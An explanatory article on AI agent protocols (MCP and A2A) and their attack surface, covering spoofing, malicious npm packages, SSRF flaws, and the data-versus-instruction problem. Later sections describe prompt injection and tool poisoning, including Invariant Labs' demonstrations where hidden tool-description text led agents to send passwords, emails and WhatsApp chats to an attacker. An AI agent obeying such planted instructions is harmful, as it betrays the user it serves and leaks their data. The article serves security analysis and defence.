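# Interoperability standards and attack surface in AI agent ecosystems

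## Agents, their protocols and what an attack surface is

An interoperability standard is a published set of rules that lets independently built systems work together without a private arrangement, as email and the web do. Since late 2024, technology companies have been writing such standards for AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. The standards are meant to let one firm's agent use another firm's tools or hand work to another firm's agent. People who mean harm can follow public rules too, so a standard that lets strangers connect to a system adds to its attack surface, which is the set of entry points, channels and data through which an outsider can affect it. Some of the added risk comes from dealing with strangers at all, some from the way language models process text, and some from decisions that a standard's authors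 or users could have made differently.

### Models, context and tools

A language model takes in text and produces more text. The text it takes in is called its context, and includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far and any attached documents. Apart from what it learned in training, the model has no other information about the task.

*MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes what happens when a model has no tools. The model suggests a list of steps, and the user opens the calendar, finds the document and sends the email by hand. The model gets no information about the result of each step, so it fills in the missing state by guessing and can lead the user through wrong steps that waste hours.

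A tool is a function in an ordinary program, such as a database search or a command that sends an email, with a written description of what it does. The model cannot run the function itself, so it writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that gives the tool's name and the values to use. The surrounding application reads the call, runs the function and adds the output to the context, which the model uses to choose its next step. An agent repeats this cycle until the task is done or something stops it. The model's output can therefore trigger real actions, and much of its input comes from neither the user nor the developer.

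Without a standard, every pairing of application and tool needs its own connector. *A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of one of the agent protocols, describes a standard as reducing N × M integrations to N + M. Ten applications and twenty tools need 200 private connectors without a common protocol, but thirty implementations with one.

### One exchange over MCP

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as an open standard that AI applications use to find and call tools and data sources. The *Architecture overview* in MCP's documentation distinguishes three parties. The host is the AI application, such as a chat program or code editor. A server is a program that offers tools or data. The host runs one client for each server it connects to, and the client handles the traffic with that server. Some servers run on the user's own machine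 and others on the service provider's computers.

The documentation's example is a question about the weather. The client first sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server returns a list of its tools, here a calculator and a weather service, with a name, a plain-language description and a schema for each. The schema formally defines the inputs the tool accepts. The host merges the lists from all its servers into a single registry and makes it available to the model, which from then on reads the descriptions as part of its input.

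A user now asks about the weather in San Francisco. The model matches the question against the tool descriptions, picks `weather_current`, and writes a call with the location and preferred units. The host intercepts the call, identifies which server provides the tool, and sends that server a `tools/call` request. The server returns a line of text saying that it is 68°F and partly cloudy, with a light wind from the west. The host appends this text to the conversation, and the model uses it to write an answer.

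The server's operator supplies text to the model twice in this exchange, in the tool descriptions and in the result. The tool list can also change between requests, and a server may respond to a call by asking the user for more information before continuing. The standard covers only the exchange of context and leaves its use, including what the model does with this text, to the application.

### What a specification requires

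Internet specifications use words in capitals, defined in the 1997 memo RFC 2119, to show how strict each rule is. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD marks a recommendation, which an implementer may set aside for good reason after weighing the consequences. MAY marks an option.

Much of MCP's security depends on which requirements are marked MUST and which SHOULD. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tool calls, servers MUST validate inputs and sanitise outputs. Clients SHOULD validate results before passing them to the model. There SHOULD also always be a human who can refuse a tool call, but because this is only a recommendation, an application that never asks its user for approval can still comply with the standard.

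The specification divides these duties a little oddly. It requires servers to sanitise their output, but a hostile server will ignore this, and the client can't see whether it complied. The client can check the output it receives and has something to lose if it doesn't, yet the specification only recommends that it check. There are reasons for this leniency. An agent that runs overnight has nobody available to click a button, and the specification deliberately leaves the form of user interaction open.

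The US National Security Agency regards the result as too loose. Its May 2026 guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, notes that authorisation in MCP is optional and that many implementations omit authentication entirely. It also quotes the standard's documentation: "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level."

### Delegation over A2A

Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025. It lets one agent find another and delegate a task to it, whereas MCP connects an agent to tools. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts both standards, describes A2A using four objects. An Agent Card is a file that lists an agent's identity, skills, address and login method. A task is a unit of work with an identifier, a state and a history. Messages carry text, files or structured data between the two agents, and an artifact is the task's output.

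Suppose a company's agent needs a contract checked for compliance. It fetches the Agent Card of a specialist agent at another firm, which lists compliance review among its services. It logs in by the method the card specifies and sends a message with the contract. The remote agent either replies at once or opens a task, whose progress the company's agent can follow. The remote agent may pause to request more information. The task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected, and a completed task can return an artifact, such as a list of problem clauses.

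The client never sees how the remote agent reached its result. A2A's designers intended this, so that a firm could offer its agent to others without exposing the agent's reasoning, memory or tools. But it also means the client can't verify what happened to the contract, and the card it relied on is the remote agent's description of itself, which need not be signed. Lotfi and colleagues contrast these opaque peers with MCP servers, which they describe as tool providers under the host's full control, but a host only partly controls a remote MCP server. The host decides whether to call the server and what to send, while someone else's computer runs the code and produces the answer.

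In practice one agent may use both protocols, MCP to query its company's own databases and A2A to pass specialised work outside.

The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, hosts both standards. Block, Anthropic and OpenAI launched it in December 2025, and Anthropic contributed MCP. A2A had been with the Linux Foundation since June 2025 and moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026 (Axios, *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*, 2026). By October, the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) reported 305 member organisations.

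MCP is very widely used. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million monthly downloads of the standard's software development kits in July 2026, four times the level at the start of the year, and over 950 servers in the directory for Anthropic's own products. Automated systems download the same library repeatedly, so the download figure measures activity better than it measures the number of users. The public figures for A2A are vaguer. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports more than 150 supporting organisations, up from about 50 at launch, though an organisation can support a standard without using it. It also mentions production deployments in several industries.

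Vehicle-to-everything communication (V2X) is radio messaging between vehicles, roadside equipment and other road users. For example, a car might broadcast its position, speed and heading so that nearby cars can warn of a collision. V2X is a useful comparison for agents that read prose because its receivers also act on messages from strangers, but are conventional programs that read fixed fields.

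### Injection and spoofing

Prompt injection is text placed where a model will read it so that the model treats it as an instruction. The text may sit in a web page, an email, a tool result or a tool's description. When it sits in a tool's description, the attack is called tool poisoning. The NSA warns that injected text can spread when one agent's output becomes another's input, because the second agent may treat the text as a prompt and pass it on.

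Spoofing means pretending to be another party, or sending false data as if it were genuine. Someone who hijacks a session between an MCP client and a server can pose as the client. A roadside radio transmitter can send reports of a car that does not exist.

Spoofing requires a falsehood about the sender or the world, but injection can work even when the sender is correctly identified and every factual statement in the message is true. It succeeds if the model follows an instruction in text that it should have treated as data. Verifying the sender's identity therefore helps a good deal against impostors but much less against injection.

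### Measuring an attack surface

The phrase "attack surface" was informal at first. Michael Howard of Microsoft used it for the features of Windows that attackers often exploited. He and two colleagues scored seven versions of Windows on twenty such features, weighting each by expert judgement, and by this measure Windows Server 2003 had the smallest surface. The scores matched the general opinion of the seven versions, but this is weak confirmation because experts had also chosen the weights. It is stronger evidence that the scores also matched how the versions had fared against worms such as Code Red.

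Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, defined the attack surface formally. They had tried Howard's method on four versions of Linux and found no systematic way to set the weights, so they counted every feature equally. Their own metric is based on three kinds of resource: methods (the functions in a program's code), channels (such as network connections) and data items (such as files). A resource belongs to the attack surface if an attacker can use it to send data into the system or get data out.

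Each resource then receives a weight, the ratio of the damage an attacker could do with it to the effort of using it. A function that runs with an administrator's privileges weighs more than one that runs with an ordinary user's. Writing r for this ratio, and M, C and D for the methods, channels and data items within an attacker's reach, the measurement is three sums:

(Σ r(m) over M, Σ r(c) over C, Σ r(d) over D)

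The definition fits the weather exchange closely. Manadhata and Wing count a method as an entry point when an outsider calls it, when it reads from a shared data store, or when it calls another system and receives something back. Although an MCP client starts every exchange with its server, the code that receives the tool list and the results is still an entry point.

The weights fit agents less well, because the weight of an entry point depends on everything else the agent can do. In conventional software, a function that fetches the weather has few privileges, so it adds little to the attack surface. In an agent, the text that function returns enters the context the model uses to direct its other tools. If one of those tools sends email, text in a weather report could cause the agent to send harmful messages.

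No weight is negative, so adding an interface without removing anything else never lowers the total, and adding one that an attacker can use raises it. MCP and A2A therefore enlarge the attack surface of the systems that adopt them, as would any feature that accepts outside data. A larger surface means that an attacker is likely to exploit existing bugs with less effort and to greater effect, but it doesn't mean there are more bugs. Manadhata and Wing used their metric only to compare similar systems, such as two versions of one operating system or two file servers that do the same job.

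Whether MCP enlarges an agent's attack surface therefore depends on the comparison. An agent with an MCP connection has a larger surface than the same agent with no connection, but it also does more. Compared with an agent that uses 200 private connectors, each with its own code and mistakes, its surface could be larger or smaller. A third comparison is with an application whose maker built in the same tools. In a post on tool annotations, Model Context Protocol (2026) argues that a single injected instruction could make an agent with unrestricted command-line access leak data, whether the tool came over MCP or with the application. According to the post, MCP makes tools easier to combine, and users routinely mix tools from several servers in one session, which creates risk through the combination. The standard's maintainers have an interest in arguing that built-in tools are also dangerous,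 but their point about combinations is more credible because it is a concession.

### A test for where a risk comes from

A comparison shows how much risk a standard adds, but not whether that added risk was avoidable. Three questions help determine this, each about whether the risk would remain if one thing about the system were changed.

- Would the risk remain if conventional programs stood at both ends and everyone followed the best rules anyone could write, with strangers still free to join? Then it is inherent in open coordination.
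- Would it disappear if a conventional program, reading fixed fields, took the place of the language model? Then it follows from models reading instructions and data together.
- Would a different rule, default or setting remove it and still let strangers join? Then it follows from a choice by the standard's authors or its users.

The NSA gives the example of a travel assistant that turns a request of a few words into flights, visa requirements and an itinerary. Suppose it also books hotels through servers run by strangers. A hotel might advertise a room it does not have, which is an inherent risk that a human travel agent also faces. If the hotel's listing contains a sentence that the assistant follows as a command, the cause is how the model processes text. If the assistant pays without asking because its maker skipped the recommended confirmation, the cause is the maker's choice.

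To tell whether a standard's writers or its users are responsible for a choice, Lotfi and colleagues assume full compliance, meaning that every party obeys each MUST and SHOULD and switches on every optional safeguard. An attack that still succeeds cannot be blamed on a careless user. It may result from a missing rule or from a problem that no rule would solve. For example, a standard can require an unfamiliar agent to sign a claim about its own competence, but the signature does not make the claim true.

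Real incidents often have several causes, so the questions apply to each step. The assistant that obeys a planted sentence and then pays without confirmation has failed twice, and a confirmation prompt could have prevented the loss without improving the model. The answers also depend on how open the system must be. The travel company could make false vacancies rarer by inspecting every hotel before admitting it, but strangers could no longer simply join. Since this lowers the risk by giving up openness, the risk is still inherent in an open system and not somebody's mistake.

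## More reachable parties and shared code

A standard saves work by replacing private connectors, but those connectors also limited which parties could reach each other. Connecting each of 20 AI applications to each of 300 online services would take 20 × 300 = 6,000 private connectors, while a standard requires 20 + 300 = 320 implementations.

In practice nobody would have written all 6,000 connectors. Each one takes time to write and maintain, so an application's developers would have picked the services their users asked for, read the documentation, obtained login keys and perhaps signed a contract. If each of the 20 teams had built 15 connectors, only 300 of the 6,000 pairs could have exchanged data. Once every party follows the standard, all 6,000 pairs can connect without a prior agreement. Newcomers gain the most. The operator of a 301st service once had to persuade 20 teams to write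 a connector, but now any operator, honest or malicious, can make a service available to all 20 applications by writing one implementation.

A user or administrator normally still has to add a server before an agent can use it, so fewer than the 6,000 possible connections actually exist. But users now choose the connections instead of developers, and most users know less about software than developers do.

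### Counting servers, tools and applications

The largest census of tools is the UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), which collected 73,338 possible MCP servers from GitHub and from Smithery, a registry of MCP servers. Removing duplicates, projects without GitHub stars, and entries that were not servers left 19,388. These servers offered 177,436 tools in February 2026, about 36 times as many as in January 2025. *Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) gives a total of nearly 60,000 servers at about the same time. Stein's filters probably explain much of the difference. The census also omits servers that companies keep private.

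In *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) found 1,723 open-source programs on GitHub that can use MCP servers, counting only projects with at least ten stars. Combining each program with each of Stein's 19,388 servers gives roughly 33 million possible pairs. Some of those pairs wouldn't work, since some servers only suit particular machines or accounts, but private connectors could never have made nearly as many possible.

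The things agents can do through these connections have also changed. Stein sorted the tools into those that read data, those that help with reasoning, and those that change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file, sending an email or transferring money. Tools that change things rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, though they make up only 36% of published tools. Much of the growth came from general tools that let an agent control a web browser or a whole computer. Servers that can make payments are a small group, but their number grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

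The 65% figure is uncertain, partly because Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers, about a fifth, to download records. The method also counts one installation as one use of every tool on the server, and it misses remote servers and chatbots' ready-made connectors. Stein warns that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out. The rise is easier to believe than the exact level. Among servers published by registered companies, the share went from 21% to 71%, so hobby projects probably don't explain the rise.

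Most applications don't make up for the added power with closer supervision. Majeed and colleagues found that 37.2% stop for a person's approval before a tool runs, while 90.8% keep some kind of log, which helps an investigator afterwards but doesn't prevent harm.

Public standards also let unknown clients reach servers. A private connector has one known caller, but a server that follows a public standard will answer any program that follows it too, unless the owner requires a login. The security company CloudSEK reports that a survey by another firm, Knostic, found 1,862 MCP servers exposed on the internet. Knostic checked 119 of them by hand, and all 119 showed their internal tool lists to anyone who asked.

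### From a reviewed store to any repository

Before MCP, the best-known way to give a model outside tools was the ChatGPT plugin, which OpenAI introduced in 2023. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) reports that each plugin had a manifest, a file listing every operation the plugin could perform and its inputs. The plugin's code ran on the provider's computers, not the user's, and each plugin had to pass automated and human checks before it appeared in the store. Few developers or users adopted plugins, partly because writing a manifest took programming skill and a manifest could not describe a longer procedure. OpenAI shut the system down in April 2024.

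MCP servers undergo no compulsory review. People typically install them straight from code repositories, and many run on the user's machine with the user's access to files. Majeed and colleagues contrast this with ordinary software libraries, where a package manager determines how a program declares and obtains them. MCP servers have no common equivalent, and each application handles them in its own way.

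The best-known abuse of this freedom involved Postmark, a service that companies use to send email from their software. Postmark had put the code of its official MCP server on GitHub but says it had not published it on npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. The name `postmark-mcp` was still free there, and a developer with no connection to the company copied the official code and published it under that name.

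The security company Koi discovered the fraud after its monitoring software flagged a change in the package's behaviour. Koi found that the first 15 versions worked as promised. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September 2025, added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to a server the developer controlled. Such emails often contain password resets and invoices. OSV, a public vulnerability database, independently lists the package as malicious from the same version in *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), dated 26 September. The developer deleted the package from npm when Koi asked for an explanation, but copies already installed kept working.

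The size of the theft is uncertain. Koi cited 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that a fifth were in active use, and estimated that about 300 organisations were affected and 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen a day. The email company Paubox reports only 1,643 downloads in total. If that is right, the weekly rate can't have lasted much more than a week, and Koi's estimate of 300 organisations is probably too high.

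A reviewed store would have stopped some of this. Checking who the publisher was would have exposed the impersonation at the first version. Code review alone would have caught the theft only if it was repeated for the sixteenth version, because the first 15 were harmless. The plugin store also had a gap, because plugin code ran on the provider's computers, where OpenAI could not see it. A dishonest provider could have copied emails there without changing the manifest that OpenAI had reviewed. The store's main protection against this kind of theft would have been knowing who the provider was.

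The language model played no part in the theft. Nobody planted an instruction for it to read, and the agent called a tool that did what it promised but also carried out the theft. Koi argues that agents make such packages more dangerous because they call a tool hundreds of times without checking what else it does, but a conventional mailing program would do the same, so the risk would remain if one replaced the model. Anyone who runs a stranger's code accepts some chance that the stranger is dishonest. The borrowed name was avoidable, since Postmark could have registered it first or npm could have asked for proof of a connection with the company.

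In June 2026, OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) listed another package that used this trick, `mcp-server-postgres`. Its name was almost the same as that of an official database server, but lacked the publisher's prefix. The fake package sent the computer's name to an outsider as soon as someone installed it.

### The same libraries underneath

The 320 implementations in the example are not fully independent, because most developers handle the protocol's messages with a ready-made library, called a software development kit (SDK), instead of writing that code themselves. Majeed and colleagues found that 81.1% of the applications they studied use an official MCP SDK. At that rate, about 16 of the 20 applications would contain official SDK code, and all of those written in the same language would share the same code and its flaws.

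Switching to an SDK in another language doesn't always avoid a vulnerability. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project's security policy says that many MCP vulnerabilities come from patterns or behaviour that several SDKs share. The security researcher felixbillieres reports in *MCP Security Research*, for example, that both the Python and TypeScript SDKs fetched an address supplied by a server without checking where it led.

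A flaw in the MCP Inspector, an official program for testing servers, shows how shared tools can spread a mistake. The Inspector has two parts, a page in the developer's browser and a helper program on the same machine that can start other programs. The helper did not check who was sending it requests. Lumelsky (2025) explains in *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector* that a malicious website could therefore send it commands through a visiting developer's browser and take over the developer's machine. The command in the official quickstart guide started the Inspector without this check, so ordinary use put developers at risk. The security company Tenable counted more than 38,000 downloads of the Inspector a week.

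The US government's vulnerability database published the flaw in June 2025 with a severity score of 9.4 out of 10 (NVD, *CVE-2025-49596 Detail*, 2025). A researcher had told Anthropic about it on 26 March, and Lumelsky's company, Oligo Security, reported it again on 18 April. Anthropic fixed it in version 0.14.1, in which the helper requires a secret token by default and refuses requests from unknown websites. The cause was an unsafe default in one widely used program, so the fix didn't require changing the protocol's rules or excluding anybody.

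Example code can also spread mistakes when developers copy it. CloudTweaks (2026) describes three flaws in Anthropic's reference server for Git, a system for tracking changes in code. One flaw let an attacker overwrite files, and all three affected default installations. Shahar Tal, chief executive of the security company Cyata, argued that if Anthropic could get its own reference server wrong, anyone could get MCP security wrong. CloudTweaks adds that flaws in a reference server spread because others are expected to imitate it. This is plausible, but estimating the harm would require counting the servers that copied the faulty code.

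### Who should check the command

The sharpest dispute over shared code is about how an application starts a local server. In MCP's local mode, called stdio, the application starts the server as a program on the same machine by running a command from its configuration. The official SDKs run whatever command the application gives them. If an application lets outsiders influence its configuration, they can make it run a program of their choice.

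In April 2026, OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* called this a critical vulnerability at the core of MCP. OX ran commands on six live platforms and found weaknesses in widely used products, including the AI gateway LiteLLM and the code editor Windsurf. It also placed a malicious test server in nine of eleven MCP registries. OX asked Anthropic to restrict what the SDKs would run, arguing that this one change would protect every downstream project.

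Anthropic declined and described the behaviour as expected. Flyingpenguin's blog post *Ox Security Report* quotes its reply: "we believe that this design does represent a secure default." LangChain, which makes a popular library for building agents, answered that an application's author must check input from untrusted sources. The developers of FastMCP, another library, said that this mode is meant to start programs.

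There are good arguments for the refusal. A function meant to start programs must be able to do so, and a local server can already do much of what its user can do. The Model Context Protocol project's policy states that local mode is not a sandbox, meaning an enclosure that limits what a program can touch. OX's figure of 150 million downloads covers all copies of software that contains the function, but the danger exists only where an application passes outsiders' text to it. OX sells protection against such flaws, and flyingpenguin's author promotes a competing design of his own.

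Still, OX listed ten products with the problem, and a default that so many teams misuse is a poor one even if the documentation explains it. OX proposed that the SDKs accept only commands on an approved list, or start only servers declared in advance in a manifest, with a riskier mode that developers with unusual needs could deliberately turn on. None of these rules would stop strangers from offering servers.

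One of OX's findings weakens the case for the approved list. Flowise, a program for building agents, already accepted only certain commands and removed special characters. OX bypassed these checks in one step because an approved program could itself start others. A similar list inside the SDKs would probably fail in the same way, though OX's supporters take the bypass as proof that applications cannot solve the problem alone. Starting only declared servers is the stronger proposal because the application would choose between fixed commands and never build one from untrusted text.

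Responsibility is therefore shared between the application developers, who let untrusted text into a sensitive setting, and the SDK developers, who kept a default that makes this mistake very dangerous. According to flyingpenguin, Anthropic responded to OX's first report by adding advice to its security documentation to use local servers with caution.

### One flaw at five organisations

Some mistakes recur even when teams share no code. One is server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which a server fetches an address that an outsider has chosen. The server often sits inside a private network, so the outsider can use it to reach internal systems that would refuse a direct connection. An MCP server is open to SSRF if one of its tools accepts a web address from an agent and fetches it without checking where it leads.

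Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports that the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin found this flaw in servers from five organisations: Google, the bank JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the city of Tangerang in Indonesia. All five have fixed it. In its public advisory, Google credits Mohiuddin and rates the flaw 8.0 out of 10. Its server, which connects agents to databases, did not check the addresses it contacted or limit redirects, which send a program from one address to another. Most details of the other cases come from Mohiuddin, who also says that five US federal servers have unresolved problems.

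Mohiuddin argued in May 2026 that the problem was structural. He predicted that, if so, teams with no common code or owner would all produce it, and he regards the five fixes as confirmation. He gave his reasons, under the name Syed, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's standards. The draft, *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), points to misplaced trust. A server's developer assumes that the inputs come from an authorised application that has checked them, but a model chose them, perhaps after reading text that an attacker had planted.

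This may well explain why a competent team forgets the check. Someone who builds a public web form expects strangers to enter bad input, but a request from the user's own agent seems as trustworthy as one from a colleague. The draft also claims, too strongly, that the specification contains no binding security requirements. Under the specification, servers MUST validate their inputs, so a server that fetches any address it receives already breaks a binding rule. But the rule is vague. It does not tell developers to check the IP address behind a web address when connecting, as Mohiuddin recommends, or to check again after every redirect.

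Bishop Fox's *Otto Support*, however, describes SSRF in MCP servers as an old web vulnerability in a new setting, and *MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes such flaws to developers who omit strict input checks for the sake of flexibility or speed. If so, Mohiuddin's prediction is weak evidence that the protocol encourages the flaw, because unrelated teams made the same mistake in ordinary web services long before MCP and would be expected to repeat it in MCP servers anyway. He was also looking for this flaw, and his five discoveries are hard to interpret without the number of servers he examined.

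JPMorgan's case is better explained by carelessness than by a structural problem. Its documentation-search server had two tools for fetching pages. One checked each address against a list of approved sites, and the other fetched any address. JPMorgan's team had started from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller, so it added the risky feature itself, and the first tool shows that it clearly knew how to make that feature safe. The security feed CraftedSignal describes a similar lapse in an MCP security library, which left out SSRF protections found in the protocol's own guidance.

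Larger surveys don't settle how common the flaw is. Hou and colleagues built a program that traces unsafe data through a server's code and ran it on 15,452 repositories. It flagged 424 servers, and manual review confirmed 118 unsafe paths in 87 of those servers, about 0.6% of the repositories. That figure covers several kinds of flaw, including SSRF, yet CloudSEK cites an analysis by BlueRock Security that found 36.7% of more than 7,000 servers vulnerable to SSRF alone. Hou and colleagues and BlueRock must have counted different things. Hou and colleagues counted only flaws confirmed by manual review, so their figure is closer to a minimum. Their program found 30 of 32 known vulnerabilities in a trial, but it may do worse on unfamiliar code. BlueRock's figure may include servers that can fetch arbitrary addresses but whose owners intended this or blocked it elsewhere.

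If MCP servers that fetch addresses had the flaw much more often than ordinary web services that do the same, the protocol or its trust assumptions would be a likely cause. Neither survey figure measures that difference, so Mohiuddin's evidence supports only a weaker claim, that MCP has created thousands of new places for an old mistake and that its general rule about checking inputs has not prevented it. Developers can avoid the mistake, because a server can check addresses and still accept requests from strangers. The fault therefore lies with them, and a more specific rule would help them.

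*Breaking the Control Plane*, a TROOPERS conference talk about an Atlassian MCP server with more than four million downloads, argues that an old flaw can do more harm in a new place. MCP servers often hold working passwords and connect to internal systems, yet companies treat them as mere developer tools and seldom plan for attacks on them.

### Less private code and shared repairs

Wang and colleagues describe how developers, before they had shared code, wrote separate code for each tool, with its own data formats and login method, and how a small change on the tool's side could break it. They consider this approach costly and prone to error, especially with many tools. Outside researchers can rarely inspect such private code, so its flaws seldom reach a public database. MCP has a long list of published flaws partly because its code is easy to examine.

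In the original example, suppose that one in a hundred private connectors has a serious flaw, and that the same is true of implementations of the standard. Of 6,000 private connectors, 60 would be flawed, and each would endanger one pair of application and service and need its own repair. Of 300 services that follow the standard, three would be flawed, and since each can connect to 20 applications, they would also endanger 60 pairs. The chance of a flaw in any of the 20 applications would be lower, a little under one in five, but a single flawed application would endanger 300 pairs at once.

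On these assumptions, a standard does not make the average pair safer, and counting the applications makes it somewhat less safe. The standard does reduce the number of repairs from 60 to about three. Shared code may also have fewer flaws because more people examine it, though the figures here don't include that effect. However, the remaining failures are larger. If 16 of the applications used the same SDK, one flaw in it could affect 16 × 300 = 4,800 pairs until someone fixed it.

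A fix to shared code reaches people only when they install it. The Inspector's new defaults protected everyone who upgraded, but Lumelsky points out that some projects keep their own copy of the Inspector, which a developer has to update separately. When the maintainers of the official SDKs learn of a flaw in one SDK, they check the others and coordinate the fixes, so that publishing one fix doesn't reveal an unfixed flaw in another.

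By contrast, five teams had to fix the five SSRF flaws separately, because each flaw was in a team's own code, outside the part that the standard covers. Those fixes did not help the next team that wrote a tool to fetch web pages. An SDK could include a function that fetches addresses safely. Developers would then have one less check to remember, but a mistake in that function would affect every server that relied on it.

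## Instructions and data in the same text

A server can check a web page's address before fetching the page, but that check doesn't cover the text on it. The text goes into the model's context, where the model may follow it as instructions. The American telephone network once had a similar fault, which engineers fixed in the 1980s, but only part of their remedy works for language models.

### Control tones on a speech line

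In the 1960s, anyone who played a 2,600 Hz tone into an AT&T pay phone could make calls without paying. Bruce Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, recalls that a hacker named John Draper produced the tone with a toy whistle from a cereal box. Other people imitated the tones that signalled dropped coins or the tones that repair equipment used. The tricks worked because AT&T sent its own commands along the same path as callers' voices, a practice called in-band signalling.

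AT&T could change the tones, make them more complicated or try to keep them secret. Each change stopped some tricks, but new ones remained possible as long as callers could make sounds on the channel that carried commands. Signalling System 7, a standard of the 1980s, ended the problem by moving the commands to a separate channel, so equipment no longer treated a caller's whistle as a command.

Schneier, a security expert, argues that language models have the same fault, which he calls "the commingling of data and commands". This fault also makes SQL injection possible, in which an attacker types a database command into a form that expects a name. Programmers can prevent that attack by sending the command and the name to the database separately, so that it never interprets the name as a command. A reader commenting on Schneier's *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (2025)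 points out that this solution exists even when developers neglect it, whereas in-band signalling is built into how language models work.

Part of the telephone remedy also works for AI agents, because engineers can separate commands from content everywhere outside the model. MCP already does this by putting a message's method, such as `tools/call`, in its own field, which text in a weather report cannot change. Since July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) has also required web requests to carry the method and the tool's name in their headers, so a company's network equipment can block a call without reading its content. The host can also refuse a tool call regardless of what the model writes.

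The separation between instructions and data ends when the host adds the text to the context. A telephone switch could carry speech without understanding it, but an agent has to understand what it reads. If a user asks an agent to fix the bugs that customers have reported, the agent must let strangers' reports determine which files it edits. It should act on a customer's request for larger buttons but not on a request for the company's passwords, even though both arrive through the same channel from the same kind of sender. A second channel would not help, because the difference depends on what the requests mean and what the user wanted.

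Schneier similarly says that a model's data affects its code, and that this is a feature. The wording is loose, since reading a document changes the model's output and not its trained parameters. But he is right that people use these systems because text can redirect them.

### How a model reads its context

A model receives its context as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The application inserts markers to show where the developer's instructions end and a tool's output begins, but these markers are also tokens, and the model processes them the same way as the rest. Model developers train models to prioritize instructions from the application's developer and user over text from tools, an approach called the instruction hierarchy. This training makes a model more likely to follow this priority but doesn't guarantee it. By contrast, a database that receives a name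 separately from the command cannot run the name as a command.

CERT.at (2025), Austria's national computer emergency response team, illustrates the confusion between instructions and data with a story about an actor who slipped a marriage vow into a colleague's copy of a script. The colleague spoke the vow on set, and nobody could find it in the official script, so it was unclear whether it counted as a promise. People can usually answer such questions from the setting, but a model has to infer the setting from the same text that an attacker may have written.

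Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about prompt injection, wrote in April 2025 that models trust any text that sounds convincing. He considers them very prone to the confused deputy problem, in which an outsider tricks a program into using its legitimate authority on the outsider's behalf.

One objection is that people can be tricked too. Schneier gives the example of an email assistant that receives a message telling it to forward the three most interesting recent emails to a stranger and then delete them. One of his readers replied that employers trust human assistants despite such risks and check their work. Another thought that a human assistant would, at worst, ask whether the order was genuine. Schneier answered that both kinds of assistant make mistakes, but that the frequency and kind of mistakes matter. People have long experience of how human assistants fail. A trick that works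 on a model may also work on every copy of it, which is not true of people.

### Where MCP brings in outside text

Tool descriptions enter the context before the model has called any tool, and models are meant to act on them. For instance, if a server deletes shopping baskets after 24 hours, Model Context Protocol advises its developer to say so in the tool's description, so that the model can take this into account. Each input can also have its own description. Honest descriptions also direct the model's behaviour, so a model that ignored every instruction in them would use tools badly.

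Tool results enter the model's context after a call. They can include text, images, audio, links and whole files. The server's operator often did not write this content. For example, a non-malicious email server passes on whatever people have sent to its user. An application with built-in tools has the same problem if it reads the same emails.

Error messages from a tool are also results, and under the specification, clients SHOULD pass them to the model so that it can correct itself and try again. In the specification's example, the server returns an error message stating that the departure date must be in the future, and the model is supposed to choose another date. A hostile server could use the same kind of message to suggest a harmful next step.

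MCP also lets servers reach the model through sampling, which the Agentic AI Foundation describes as a feature that lets a server ask the client for a model's output. The server supplies text for the user's model to read and receives the answer. MCP's maintainers deprecated sampling in the release of 28 July 2026. New software should not adopt it, and servers that need a model should now call a model provider directly. Sampling will stay fully functional in every version of the specification released within a year of that one. Its removal will close one route into the context, but tool descriptions and results will still enter it because an agent needs them to choose tools and use their output.

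### Invariant Labs' demonstrations

*MCP Security Notification* (2025), published by the security company Invariant Labs on 1 April, showed how attackers could use these routes and introduced the term "tool poisoning". The company built a tool that added two numbers, and it hid instructions in the tool's description. When a user of the code editor Cursor asked for a sum, the agent read a file of passwords and a private login key and sent both to the tool's server as an extra input.

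Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog did not show the full input, so the user could not see the stolen key. The model caused the attack by following the instructions in the description. Showing only part of the input was a design choice that Cursor's developers could have changed without modifying the model or MCP.

A second experiment used two servers, one trusted and one malicious. A tool description from the malicious server changed how the agent used the trusted server's email tool, and the agent sent every email to the attacker even when the user had named another recipient. The agent never had to call the malicious tool, because the model's context already included every tool's description. A log of tool calls would therefore have shown only the trusted tool, with the wrong recipient address.

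Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (7 April 2025) describes an attack on an agent connected to both a trusted WhatsApp server and an attacker's server that offered a fact of the day. The attacker's tool description was harmless when the user approved it. The second time the server started, it supplied a different description, and the application did not tell the user. The new description led the agent to send the user's chat history to the attacker in an ordinary WhatsApp message. WhatsApp's encryption didn't prevent this, because the user had authorised the agent to read and send messages. Isolating the malicious server from the rest of the computer would not have helped either, because its code only supplied text.

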